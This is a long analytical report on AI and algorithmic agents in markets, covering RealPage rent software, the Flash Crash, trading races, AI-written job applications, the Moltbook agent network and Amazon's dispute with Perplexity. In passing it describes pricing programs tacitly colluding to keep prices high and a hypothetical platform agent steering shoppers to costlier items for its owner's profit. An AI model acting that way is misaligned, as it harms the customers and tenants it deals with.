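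Calder-Wang and Kim also found that the software made rents respond faster to the market, so tenants in buildings that used it paid less in downturns and more in recoveries. To separate this effect from coordination, they compared two models of landlords' behaviour. In one, each landlord maximised its own profit, and in the other, users of the same software maximised their joint profit. The second model fitted the data better, and the $25 is the increase in markup estimated from that model.

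RealPage argues that a housing shortage is the real cause of high rents and that its software often recommends lower ones (Fortune, 2025). A shortage can explain why rents are high in a city, but not why users of the same software would price as if they had a common owner. A stronger objection is that a landlord who learns from shared data that every nearby building is full may raise the rent without any coordination. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are developing a method to distinguish the effects of shared information from those of coordination in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026).

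Landlords' gains from coordinating may also be limited. According to an analysis in PYMNTS, based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, a full building cannot take in tenants who leave a more expensive one. A landlord in a tight market therefore loses few tenants to rivals by raising the rent, even without coordination. This could explain why the $25 estimate is fairly small. It also suggests that coordination would cost tenants more in cities with many empty apartments, where competition would otherwise push rents down.

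### What the courts and new laws changed

The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, and the two sides announced a settlement in November 2025. According to Associated Press' *New limits for a rent algorithm that prosecutors say let landlords drive up prices* (2025), RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing. It agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents and, according to ProPublica, to stop conducting surveys to collect such data. The settlement also bars it from training its models on data from active leases. A court approved the deal in May 2026, although MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval final in its headline and preliminary in its summary.

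Several large landlords settled separately. A judge gave final approval to the deal with Greystar in March 2026 (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026). LivCor followed in the summer, admitting no wrongdoing (Colorado Attorney General, *LivCor Consent Judgment*, 2026). In the renters' own lawsuits, landlords agreed to pay $218 million (CRE Daily, *RealPage Landlords Settle Rent-Fixing Claims for $218M*). That is about two months of the cost that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate for all affected tenants.

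Some lawmakers went further than the federal settlement. Philadelphia and San Francisco restricted or banned such rent-setting software. In 2025, New York State prohibited landlords from using algorithms that coordinate their rents, and California banned coercing another business into adopting a price that a shared algorithm recommends. By contrast, Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, a law firm's commentary, concludes that the settlement lets landlords carry on mostly as before.

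Removing confidential data should weaken coordination. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, unequal access to data cut the price increase from 22% to 7%. But one agent there kept its better data, whereas the settlement takes confidential data away from all of RealPage's customers equally. Those customers can still share one program that learns from public rents, and in laboratory experiments, programs have kept prices high using only public prices.

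Existing landlords gained from the software, and tenants paid higher rents. Landlords who never bought it may have gained too, because higher rents nearby let them charge more. RealPage gained influence over rents for millions of homes it did not own. Calder-Wang and Kim put its share of the market for such software at over 80%. RealPage's influence is a transfer of power in the sense used in the first section, and the same thing could happen with more capable agents. If one company supplied the negotiating agents for most suppliers in the tomato market, it would know what each of them was willing to accept. Its contracts and the law would determine whether it could use that knowledge, however capable its agents were.

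### Crashes and races in financial markets

Trading programs have long bought and sold shares faster than people can follow. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. According to the official report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, this "Flash Crash" began when a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

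High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and passed them quickly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though few traders wanted to keep what it was selling. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. A five-second pause in trading stopped the fall in the contracts. Meanwhile, investors made more than 20,000 trades in individual shares and funds at prices more than 60% above or below those of moments before. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but not those of people who had sold at a loss of 30% or 40%.

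The selling program did what its owner had asked, and the crash came from how other programs responded to it. The crash permanently moved little wealth between groups, so it is stronger evidence that agent populations can be unstable than that they entrench the rich. More capable agents might detect that a price makes no sense and stop selling. But they could make the next crash worse if they all stopped buying at once, perhaps because they ran similar models.

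High-speed trading has a more regular effect on who earns what. When news raises the value of a share, anyone still offering it at the old price could lose money. Fast traders race to buy it before the seller can withdraw the offer. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. They used messages sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade, so they could identify the losers as well as the winners.

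There was about one race a minute in each of the largest companies' shares. Races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about a fifth of all trading. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The races cost investors about 0.005% of the value of their trades, or 50 cents on a trade of $10,000. That is hardly noticeable to one person, but the researchers estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's share markets.

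Automation has also saved investors money. The usual cost of trading a share is the spread, the gap between the buying price and the selling price. Someone who buys and later sells 100 shares saves $1 for every cent the spread narrows. The New York Stock Exchange automated its price quotes in 2003, one group of shares at a time, which let Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld compare shares before and after the change. They found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, especially for large companies.

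Automated trading probably left ordinary investors better off than when people handled every trade, but they did not get all of the savings. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design without speed races would cut the cost of trading by a further 17%. Dealers on the exchange floor lost much of their business to newcomers with fast computers, and a few of those newcomers became the new incumbents.

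These races offer little evidence about language-model agents, which answer far too slowly to compete in them. Winning depends more on fast connections and specialised hardware than on intelligence. Tacit collusion is more relevant because, as Calvano and colleagues note, programs in financial markets could complete millions of interactions within days or hours. They caution that their results do not apply directly, since traders usually have less power over prices than shops do. However, Fish and colleagues cite simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which Q-learning trading programs sustained profits above the competitive level.

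### When everyone can write a good application

AI weakened a signal that employers had relied on in hiring. Suppose a tailored letter adds $10 to the expected value of a freelance job application, and an hour of the applicant's time is worth $20. A skilled programmer who understands the job writes the letter in 15 minutes, at a cost of $5. A weak one would need an hour, at a cost of $20, and so sends a standard letter instead. The employer can therefore learn something about skill from the letter, even if the job involves no writing. Once AI can write a tailored letter in a minute, both programmers send one, and the employer learns less from it.

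Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied how AI-written applications affected hiring on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term work. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* reports that employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before language models became available, but not afterwards.

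Galdin and Silbert then estimated what would happen if written applications no longer revealed anything about ability. In their simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This benefits less able workers at the expense of able workers and the employers who would have hired them. The simulation uses data from one marketplace and assumes that employers find nothing to replace the information that applications used to provide.

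When cover letters become a weaker signal, employers look for other ways to judge applicants, and their choice affects who benefits. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studied an AI tool for writing cover letters on a freelance marketplace. Workers with access to it wrote better-matched letters and got more replies. But the link between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied weakened by 51%, and employers paid more attention to applicants' past work. This favours freelancers who have already completed many jobs, and makes it harder for talented newcomers to make up for a short record with a thoughtful letter.

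The effect may be smaller in ordinary hiring. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved the letters of weaker applicants most, but did not get them more interviews. The models mainly improved standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on very good letters written by people, so good writers kept some of their advantage as long as recruiters could tell who had written a letter.

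Employers can also use AI to screen the flood of applications, which could give some applicants new advantages. If a screening program had the preference for AI-written text that Laurito and colleagues found, it would penalise applicants who write their own letters, however good the letters are. Applicants could avoid that penalty by using a chatbot, but they would find it harder to guess which model an employer used and match the style it favours.

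Shared screening software could do more lasting harm. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all ten reject only about six suitable applicants in a million. If they all use the same program and it makes the same mistake each time, all ten reject the same 30%. Employers as a group would fill just as many jobs, but rank persistence would rise because the same people would be rejected everywhere, even if the average quality of decisions stayed the same.

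More capable agents could restore some of the lost information by giving every applicant a long interview or a realistic piece of work, which few employers can afford to do for 60 people. That would help able newcomers because it tests what they can do now rather than what others have already paid them to do. But it works only if applicants do the task themselves, and an agent that can write an applicant's letter can increasingly do the test as well. Employers would then have to supervise tests in person or rely on recommendations from people they know, which favour applicants who already have good connections.

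## Moltbook: a social network populated by agents

The agents on Moltbook run on language models, unlike most rent-setting and share-trading software. The website opened on 28 January 2026 and provides a public record of how such agents interact outside a laboratory. As on the discussion site Reddit, agents write posts in topic-based communities, called submolts, comment on other agents' posts, and vote posts up or down. Upvotes add to an agent's karma, a public reputation score. People may read the site, but its rules reserve posting and voting for agents.

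### How an agent joins and who directs it

Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model act on its owner's behalf. According to blocmates' *Moltbook*, an owner signs an agent up by sending it a link to a file of instructions for using the site.

The owner also controls much of what the agent does next. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the text files that store an agent's memory between sessions and let its owner set its beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some owners probably give precise orders, while others leave the agent much freedom. A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent at regular intervals. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers woke their agents every 20 minutes, which gave each about 400 visits in a week. They also scripted seven steps for every visit, starting with replies to any comments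 on the agent's own posts. An agent that always answers its commenters may therefore be following its owner's instructions.

### Twelve days of very unequal attention

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments by 15,083 accounts from the site's first twelve days. The Gini coefficient was 0.601 for posts per account and 0.992 for upvotes received. The top 1% of accounts got 97% of the upvotes. Much of this inequality comes from the top 16 accounts, and without them the coefficient for upvotes falls to 0.837.

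Comments also went mostly one way. When one account had commented on another's posts, the other had commented back on the first account's posts in only about 1% of cases. Senator_Tommy, one of the most prominent accounts, received comments from 288 other accounts and commented on the posts of 12. Exceptions included eudaemon_0, which received comments from 423 accounts and commented on the posts of 401.

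The 1% figure is probably too low. Price and colleagues collected only comments made directly on a post, and at most 100 per post, so they missed conversations further down. They also saw only a small part of the site; Li, Li and Zhou (2026) collected 290,251 posts from the same period for *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* A partial sample of comments will often include one agent's comment but miss the one made in return.

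The first quarter of accounts to post averaged 1,692 upvotes each, while the last quarter averaged 1.9. Preferential attachment, in which popularity attracts more popularity, would produce such a gap, but early accounts also had more time to collect votes. An account that joined on the second day had ten more days than one that joined on the twelfth. Price and colleagues add that the owners of early accounts may have been more skilled, or that the site may have promoted their agents.

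Comments were much less concentrated than upvotes. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) found that the top tenth of agents received nearly half of all interactions in a 2 February snapshot of 17,417 agents. The study counted replies to comments as well as comments on posts, and still found fewer two-way exchanges than chance would produce among agents with the same numbers of links.

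### Similar patterns on human sites

The largest study, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), covers the site's first eight months, with about 185,000 active agents, 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. It found many of the patterns that earlier researchers had found on Reddit and Twitter. A few posts draw enormous discussions while most draw little, and a few communities hold most of the posts. Interest also fades in a similar way, with a ten-hour-old post attracting new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post.

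Moltbook differs from Reddit in how upvotes increase with the length of a discussion. On Reddit, a discussion ten times as long has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. Agents rarely downvote posts, so downvotes don't explain the gap, and De Marzo and colleagues have not found the cause.

People produce similar patterns, so unequal attention on Moltbook is weak evidence about agents in particular. Both sites can rank posts by votes, which shows popular posts to more readers and would concentrate attention whether those readers were people or agents. Agents may still make the distribution of upvotes more unequal. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the top tenth of Moltbook's posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a distribution much more unequal than those in human social and economic systems.

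### Central agents that kept changing

Li, Li and Zhou looked at each day separately and found a pattern that seems to contradict the picture of a small elite. They ranked agents by PageRank, which gives more weight to comments from agents that themselves attract many comments. The top agents' combined share of PageRank fell sharply after the first few days and stayed low, as the number of agents interacting daily grew from 19 to a peak of more than 23,000. On any one day, fewer than ten agents ranked clearly above the rest, and these agents changed from day to day.

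The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 drew any comments, compared with 81% of posts on the site as a whole, and only one of the 45 drew recommendations of real accounts or posts. This suggests that the agents had no agreed leaders, though few of them may have seen the questions.

Popular agents seem to have had little effect on what others wrote. After an agent commented on a post, its later posts became no more similar to that post than to a random one from the same day. Agents also didn't learn from votes. Their next posts resembled their popular earlier posts no more than their unpopular ones. The agents in the naming game did adjust to one another, but they lost points for a mismatch.

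The evidence for turnover at the top has a weakness, because Li, Li and Zhou separated leading agents from the rest at the largest gap in each day's ranking. If that gap comes after second place on Monday and after sixth place on Tuesday, four agents join the leading group even if no agent has changed rank. A correlation between agents' ranks on successive days would measure turnover more directly.

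### The same inequality with different winners

Attention can be very unequal every day even if the agents that receive most of it keep changing. Suppose five agents together receive 100 comments a day.

| Agent | Comments on Monday | Comments on Tuesday | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| B | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

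The coefficient is 0.60 on both days, although A has lost its audience to B. The correlation between the two days' ranks is −0.25. If A had won on Tuesday as well, the coefficient would have been the same, but the correlation would have been 1 and there would have been a lasting hierarchy.

Adding up results over several days can partly distinguish a lasting elite from a changing set of winners, because the totals are more equal when the winners change. If five agents each won one day in five, their totals would be identical. The coefficient of 0.992 is a total for twelve days, but it doesn't show whether the same accounts kept winning, because there were 15,083 accounts. Even with a new winner every day, there would have been only twelve winners, and the coefficient could have been just as high. Researchers would need to follow the same agents for much longer to tell a lasting elite from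 a series of brief successes.

Some agents stay active. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found that 13.1% of authors posted every day in one 15-day window. The busiest account made 6,384 posts, more than 400 a day. These figures only measure how much agents post, though, and an agent can post often without attracting an audience.

### Accounts that vanish and posts that repeat

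In the twelve-day data, 46% of accounts posted or commented exactly once, and the median time between an account's first and last action was under two and a half minutes. Accounts that appear once and get no votes raise the Gini coefficient. They also make it hard to study whether ranks persist, since an account that has left has no later rank.

Much of the content was repetitive. One title, "Help my dream come true - uwu queen", appeared 413 times among the 20,040 posts. In the ten largest topics Price and colleagues identified, nearly a third of the posts were either commands to create digital tokens or strings to verify an identity. Over the eight months, spam programs flooded fewer than 1% of posts, but those posts held about half of all the comments De Marzo and colleagues had stored. They excluded these posts from their analysis; otherwise, a few spammers would have looked like the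 centre of the network.

It is also hard to tell what the agents did by themselves. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate autonomous agents from human-prompted ones by the timing of their posts. An agent woken by its heartbeat posts at regular intervals, and a person interrupts that pattern by telling it to post right away. But *Autoreflection* (2026) objects that an agent can also post irregularly because another agent mentioned it, the site limited its requests, or its owner's laptop shut down. Regular timing doesn't rule out human direction either, since an owner can write opinions into an agent's files for it to post on schedule.

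### Seventeen thousand owners

The number of agents on Moltbook is a poor measure of the number of people behind them. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a badly configured database that exposed the site's records. The records listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. One person could register agents in bulk, and the site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

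This could make inequality between people very different from inequality between agents. If every owner had one popular agent and 87 ignored ones, and the popular agents all received equal attention, the Gini coefficient among agents would be 0.989, close to the measured figure, even though attention was equal across owners. Attention could also be more concentrated among owners than among agents. If one person owned the hundred most popular agents, an elite that looked varied would belong entirely to that person. None of these studies groups attention by owner.

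The upvotes are especially doubtful. Until the site's team fixed the database on 1 February, outsiders could alter posts, and Wiz questions whether the votes and karma scores from that time are genuine. One account in the exposed records had more than 500,000 karma and 18 followers. The most popular post in the twelve-day study had 886,840 upvotes, about seven times the number of agents that posted or commented in the site's busiest week. Some of these votes could have come from agents that vote but never write, or from automated voting by a few owners. Comments are harder to fake unnoticed, because researchers can read them and see who wrote them, so the finding that the top tenth received nearly half of interactions is probably the better guide to how unequal attention was.

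### What became of the site

In February the site introduced a test meant to keep people from posting as agents, but *When Agents Talk* reports that human operators got around its verification to run spam campaigns. In March Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook. The founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, were to join Meta's AI laboratory (Sobhan, 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*).

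By then the early rush was over. The number of agents that posted or commented in a week peaked at about 124,000 around the launch and later fell by more than 90%. De Marzo and colleagues report that in early October the site still gained about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents became active daily. A small, settled population would be a better place to look for a lasting hierarchy than the population of the first twelve days, when most accounts were new and many left within minutes.

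### Why attention is not wealth or political power

Moltbook is good evidence that a few agents can attract much of a large population's attention within days, but it does not show whether that attention benefits their owners. Moltbook agents do not need upvotes, whereas agents in the simulated town with elections needed energy and dropped out when they ran short of it. The studies did not record the owners' wealth, so they cannot show whether popular agents belonged to people who were already rich or whether they made anyone richer.

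An agent could turn attention into money by selling something to its audience. Many tried, and on one day about 16% of posts mentioned cryptocurrency. But the best-known gain depended on human attention. MOLT, a cryptocurrency launched alongside the site, rose by more than 1,800% within a day, and the rise sped up after the investor Marc Andreessen followed Moltbook's account on social media.

The site offers even less evidence about political power. Upvotes give an agent no authority over other agents and no say in the rules. The company that runs Moltbook decides who may join and how the feed ranks posts. Meta, already one of the most powerful companies in social media, gained control over those decisions through an ordinary purchase, not through anything the agents did.

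## Who has agents, and who controls the places where they act

The owners of large shops and marketplaces can decide which agents to let in, which gives them the same kind of control over trade that Meta gained over Moltbook. Who benefits from agents therefore depends partly on who has them and who decides where they may go.

### Having an agent, a good one, or many

*Agentic Inequality* sorts differences in people's access to agents into availability (whether someone has an agent at all), quality (how good it is) and quantity (how many they can run). An agent may be unavailable to someone because no company offers it in their country, it costs too much, or it works badly in their language. Quality includes an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, temperament and the outside tools it can use.

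Suppose a company gives every restaurant in the tomato market a free agent that asks five suppliers a day for a price. This closes the gap between restaurants that have agents and those that don't. But a large chain pays for a stronger model and runs enough agents to ask 200 suppliers a day. If quotes are spread evenly between $18 and $24 a crate, the lowest of five averages $19.00 and the lowest of 200 averages about $18.03. The chain saves about a dollar a crate just by asking more suppliers, and its stronger model may then bargain the price down further.

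The free agent still helps the café a lot. If the owner used to ask one supplier and paid $21 on average, five quotes get the owner two thirds of the maximum possible saving from searching. The number of agents someone runs matters more when agents compete for a single thing. If 100 people each run one agent to catch a cancelled medical appointment and another person runs 100 equally fast agents, that person gets the appointment half the time.

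Running many copies of the same agent is less useful for difficult work than running different agents together. *Agentic Inequality* cites research in which larger teams did better on complex tasks, but also studies in which the benefit shrank sharply when the agents were alike. Several different cheap agents can sometimes beat one expensive agent, so a small company might make up for having lower-quality agents by using a variety of them.

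Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 20 steps without a mistake in 82% of cases, while one that is right 95% of the time does so in only 36%. Two agents could therefore seem equally good at finding a phone number but differ greatly at disputing an insurance claim. People with little money may also have nobody else to help when an agent fails, so the same mistake could do them more harm.

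### What is known about who has agents

There is little direct evidence on who uses agents. *Agentic Inequality* calls for data on use by income and region, and for tests that compare free agents with premium ones, because researchers have barely measured the effects of automated negotiation and large-scale delegation. It cites a study which found that ChatGPT use grew rapidly in low- and middle-income countries. That is encouraging for availability, but a chatbot that only answers questions can't log in, negotiate and pay as an agent can. An agent also needs software around the model and connections to other services, which only a few providers supply.

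The cost of running a model has been falling, but better models usually cost more per token (a short piece of text), and harder tasks use more tokens. Suppose a basic agent costs 10 cents per negotiation, and a premium agent uses four times as many tokens at five times the price, for a total of $2. That would consume most of the roughly $2.50 per item that a better model gained in Project Deal, but it would be negligible to a company negotiating a $50,000 contract. Premium agents are therefore worth more to people and companies that make large deals, even if everyone pays the same prices.

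Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it without a provider's permission. But users need their own hardware and technical skill to run it, which large companies are more likely to have. Renting a model online is easier, though the provider can change it or cut off access. Using a cheap model instead of the best one matters more for some jobs than for others. An older model may be good enough to fill in a form, but the result of a negotiation also depends on how good the other side's agent is.

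Agents could favour either large companies or small ones. A large company can use data from its many customers to improve its agents, which then attract more customers. But cheap agents could let a start-up do work that used to require a large staff. *Agentic Inequality* notes that in several studies AI tools helped less experienced workers most, but suggests that this equalising effect probably wouldn't last once agents run entire processes with little human help. It also cites a field experiment in which entrepreneurs in Kenya benefited unevenly from AI, as evidence that equal access may not bring equal results.

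### When access matters more than quality

Suppose a basic agent saves its user $1 per purchase and an excellent one saves $3. Someone makes 100 purchases a year, 80 of them at a shop that blocks outside agents. The excellent agent can help with only the other 20, so it saves $60. A basic agent that every shop admitted would save $100. In this example, the shop's decision about access matters more than a threefold difference in savings per purchase.

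*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that since late 2025, agents have been capable enough that the main obstacle is whether websites let them in. For years, sites used a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away, though they couldn't force them to, and looked for signs of automation such as inhumanly fast requests. Newer agents can operate an ordinary browser and imitate a person's scrolling and mouse movements, so websites have developed stronger barriers, and agent developers have found ways around them.

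A site can also slow an agent down or show it less information without telling anyone. The user doesn't see how well the agent would have done with full access, so they may blame it and switch to the site's own agent.

Amazon restricted automated visitors from several large AI companies in August 2025, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. Modern Retail (2025) reported in November that Amazon had since restricted more OpenAI programs, including one that fetches live information for ChatGPT users. Scot Wingo, whose company helps brands sell through AI agents, told Modern Retail that Amazon wants to be "the front door" of online shopping rather than a supplier that shoppers reach through another company.

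### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, tested whether a shop can use the law to keep out agents that its customers have chosen. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent that can find and buy products. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had previously sent agents into the store and had agreed to stop unless the two companies reached terms. Amazon noticed Comet's agent in early August 2025. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to give the agent a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

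Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It accused the company of covertly entering customers' private accounts (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity replied that Amazon was using its market dominance to stifle competition.

On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop Comet's agent from making purchases on Amazon while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026) describes the order as temporary. About a week later, two judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

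Three Ninth Circuit judges lifted the injunction altogether on 4 August. Their reasoning depended on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. When a user asks for a product, the agent takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the browser on the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that "whoever" means a person and that the agent is a tool. They concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

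Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the August opinion's view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

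Amazon then made two moves that rely on contract law instead of hacking law, as *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) points out. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, a new agent from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the shops Muse could visit. Users who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated terms they had agreed to. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

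### Whose customer is it?

Amazon argues that companies that buy from other businesses on a customer's behalf should identify themselves and accept a refusal, as it says food delivery apps do with restaurants. It told reporters that Meta's agent, Muse, does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could use passwords without seeing them. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised pages and show customers products that don't reflect their shopping history.

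Perplexity compares its agent to a browser that fills in an address and payment details at checkout. Amazon answers that Perplexity itself has described the agent as acting like an efficient human shopper. The appeals judges did not decide which comparison was better. Several outside groups opposed Amazon's reading of the hacking law, including the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a joint brief.

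Perplexity also argues that Amazon wants people to see advertisements and sponsored results. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that Amazon's real concern may be the tens of billions of dollars it could lose in advertising, because advertisements only work if people see them. This motive is the outlet's inference, and the security concerns could still be genuine even if Amazon also profits from excluding agents.

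A demand for consent is less one-sided when a small shop makes it. If an agent gets a florist's stock wrong or sends a flood of requests, the florist may need to keep it out. Customers can easily find another florist, but finding another marketplace with everything Amazon sells is much harder, so the same right to refuse gives a large platform much more power than it gives a florist.

### What the ruling leaves undecided

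The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Many agents run on their provider's computers instead of the user's, so the provider's servers contact the shop. Ropes & Gray warns that this design could lead to a different result. A court might treat two agents differently even if both followed the same instructions and made the same purchase.

The ruling does not settle whether Perplexity acted without authorisation either. ZwillGen, another law firm, says the ruling also leaves open whether a developer might be liable under other laws, and whether a developer could control an agent so closely that the developer itself would be accessing the website.

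A footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. An earlier case shows how much such terms can matter. The data company hiQ won a ruling that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was not unauthorised access under the hacking law. But a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against it.

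Contract terms could also shift the risk to shoppers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision, but in comments on the same page the law professor Eric Goldman asks where it leaves Perplexity's users if they are the ones accessing the site. Amazon could make most people give up their agent without a lawsuit by closing their accounts, because a closure would hurt the customer far more than it would hurt Amazon.

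### Agents that answer to users and agents that answer to shops

Amazon has agents of its own. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026), Amazon's assistant Alexa for Shopping began answering searches by default in May 2026. Amazon wants to keep other companies' agents out of its store, but it has also tested Buy For Me, a feature that buys products from other companies' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app.

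A user agent works for the person it represents, while a platform agent works for the company that runs the marketplace. Suppose two equally good kettles cost $30 and $34. The marketplace earns $2 from selling the cheaper one and $7 from the other, whose maker pays for promotion. A user agent would pick the $30 kettle. A platform agent that recommended the $34 one would earn its owner an extra $5 and cost the customer $4. A more capable platform agent could leave the customer worse off, because it would be better at finding people who won't compare prices.

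A platform agent can still be useful because it may know more about stock, delivery and returns than an outside agent. A platform that gives bad advice could also lose customers, but only if they notice, and blocking outside agents removes the easiest way for them to check.

An independent agent may have the same conflict of interest if its provider earns commissions from sellers. Meta does not own a general store like Amazon's, but it earns most of its revenue from advertisers. *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) lists how money will change hands among the questions the companies have yet to settle. Subscriptions would give providers less reason to favour sellers, but only people who could afford them would benefit. If free agents earn their money from sellers and paid agents earn it from users, free agents could close the gap in who has an agent, but wealthier people would tend to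 have more loyal ones, even if both kinds ran the same model.

The outcome also matters for smaller AI companies. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that the company was talking to possible partners about outside agents. If shops admit only agents whose providers have signed a deal, large providers will have the most to offer because they have many users, and a start-up might never get access even if its agent is better.

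### Four proposals for more equal access

The table compares four proposals with the framework and adds a separate column for access to shops. It counts an improvement only if the proposal itself would cause it.

| Proposal | Having an agent | Quality | Quantity | Access to shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal starting budgets | No | No | Limits what extra agents can buy | No |
| A public basic agent | Yes | Raises the minimum | No | No |
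| Matching similar agents | No | Within each deal | No | May reduce choice |
| Rights of access and portability | No | Lets agents use more tools | No | Yes |

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would spend on shared resources such as computing power or priority for urgent tasks. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judged a division fair if it passed an "envy test", meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and remaining currency to their own.

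Equal budgets would stop rich users from outbidding everyone else, but they don't make agents equally good at bidding. If Ben's agent pays 70 credits for computing time that a better agent would have got for 50, Ben ends up with less despite starting with the same budget. That happened in Project Deal, where budgets were equal but some models were better than others. The budgets would also have to belong to people, not agents. Otherwise someone with 50 agents would receive 50 budgets, and registering many agents could be as easy as it was on Moltbook. Budgets also wouldn't stay equal for long if users could buy more credits with ordinary money.

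*Virtual Agent Economies* acknowledges that better agents might bid more effectively, and that people without agents would need another way to take part. Equal budgets seem most suitable where a public body already controls something scarce, such as computing time at universities, and would do little for someone buying a car.

A public basic agent, run or subsidised by the government, would help those people more directly. *Agentic Inequality* discusses "universal basic agency", the idea that everyone is entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others have better ones. It cites Taiwan's digital public services as an encouraging precedent, though they were not a trial of public agents, and mentions early proposals for public AI in several countries.

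Such an agent should help most with tasks in which users are not competing. If it fills in a form for housing benefit correctly, the applicant gets the money no matter how good a landlord's agent is. In a rent negotiation, a landlord with a better agent could still get most of the gains. A single public provider would also create new risks, because everyone would depend on the same system and be exposed to its mistakes. *Agentic Inequality* warns that such a provider could weaken competition, and asks whether subsidies for private agents would work better.

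Matching agents of similar ability, the remedy discussed with the yard-sale model, would help with negotiations. It works best between equals, such as two people trading used furniture, but households mostly buy from companies. A company would have to use a basic agent with any customer who has one, and it might prefer to turn the customer away or offer a fixed price. Someone would also have to test every agent and stop companies from passing off a strong agent as a weak one. Even perfect matching would not make results equal. Imas, Lee and Misra found that results also depend on who instructs the agents.

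*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues instead for a right of access, under which people could normally send an agent to any service they may use themselves. The agent would have to identify itself as authorised, and the platform would have to disclose its restrictions and limit them to concrete problems such as fraud or overloaded servers. A platform could not exclude agents merely to protect its own assistant. Portability would let customers take their purchase history and other data with them. An outside agent could then use that history, which would partly answer Amazon's complaint about personalisation.

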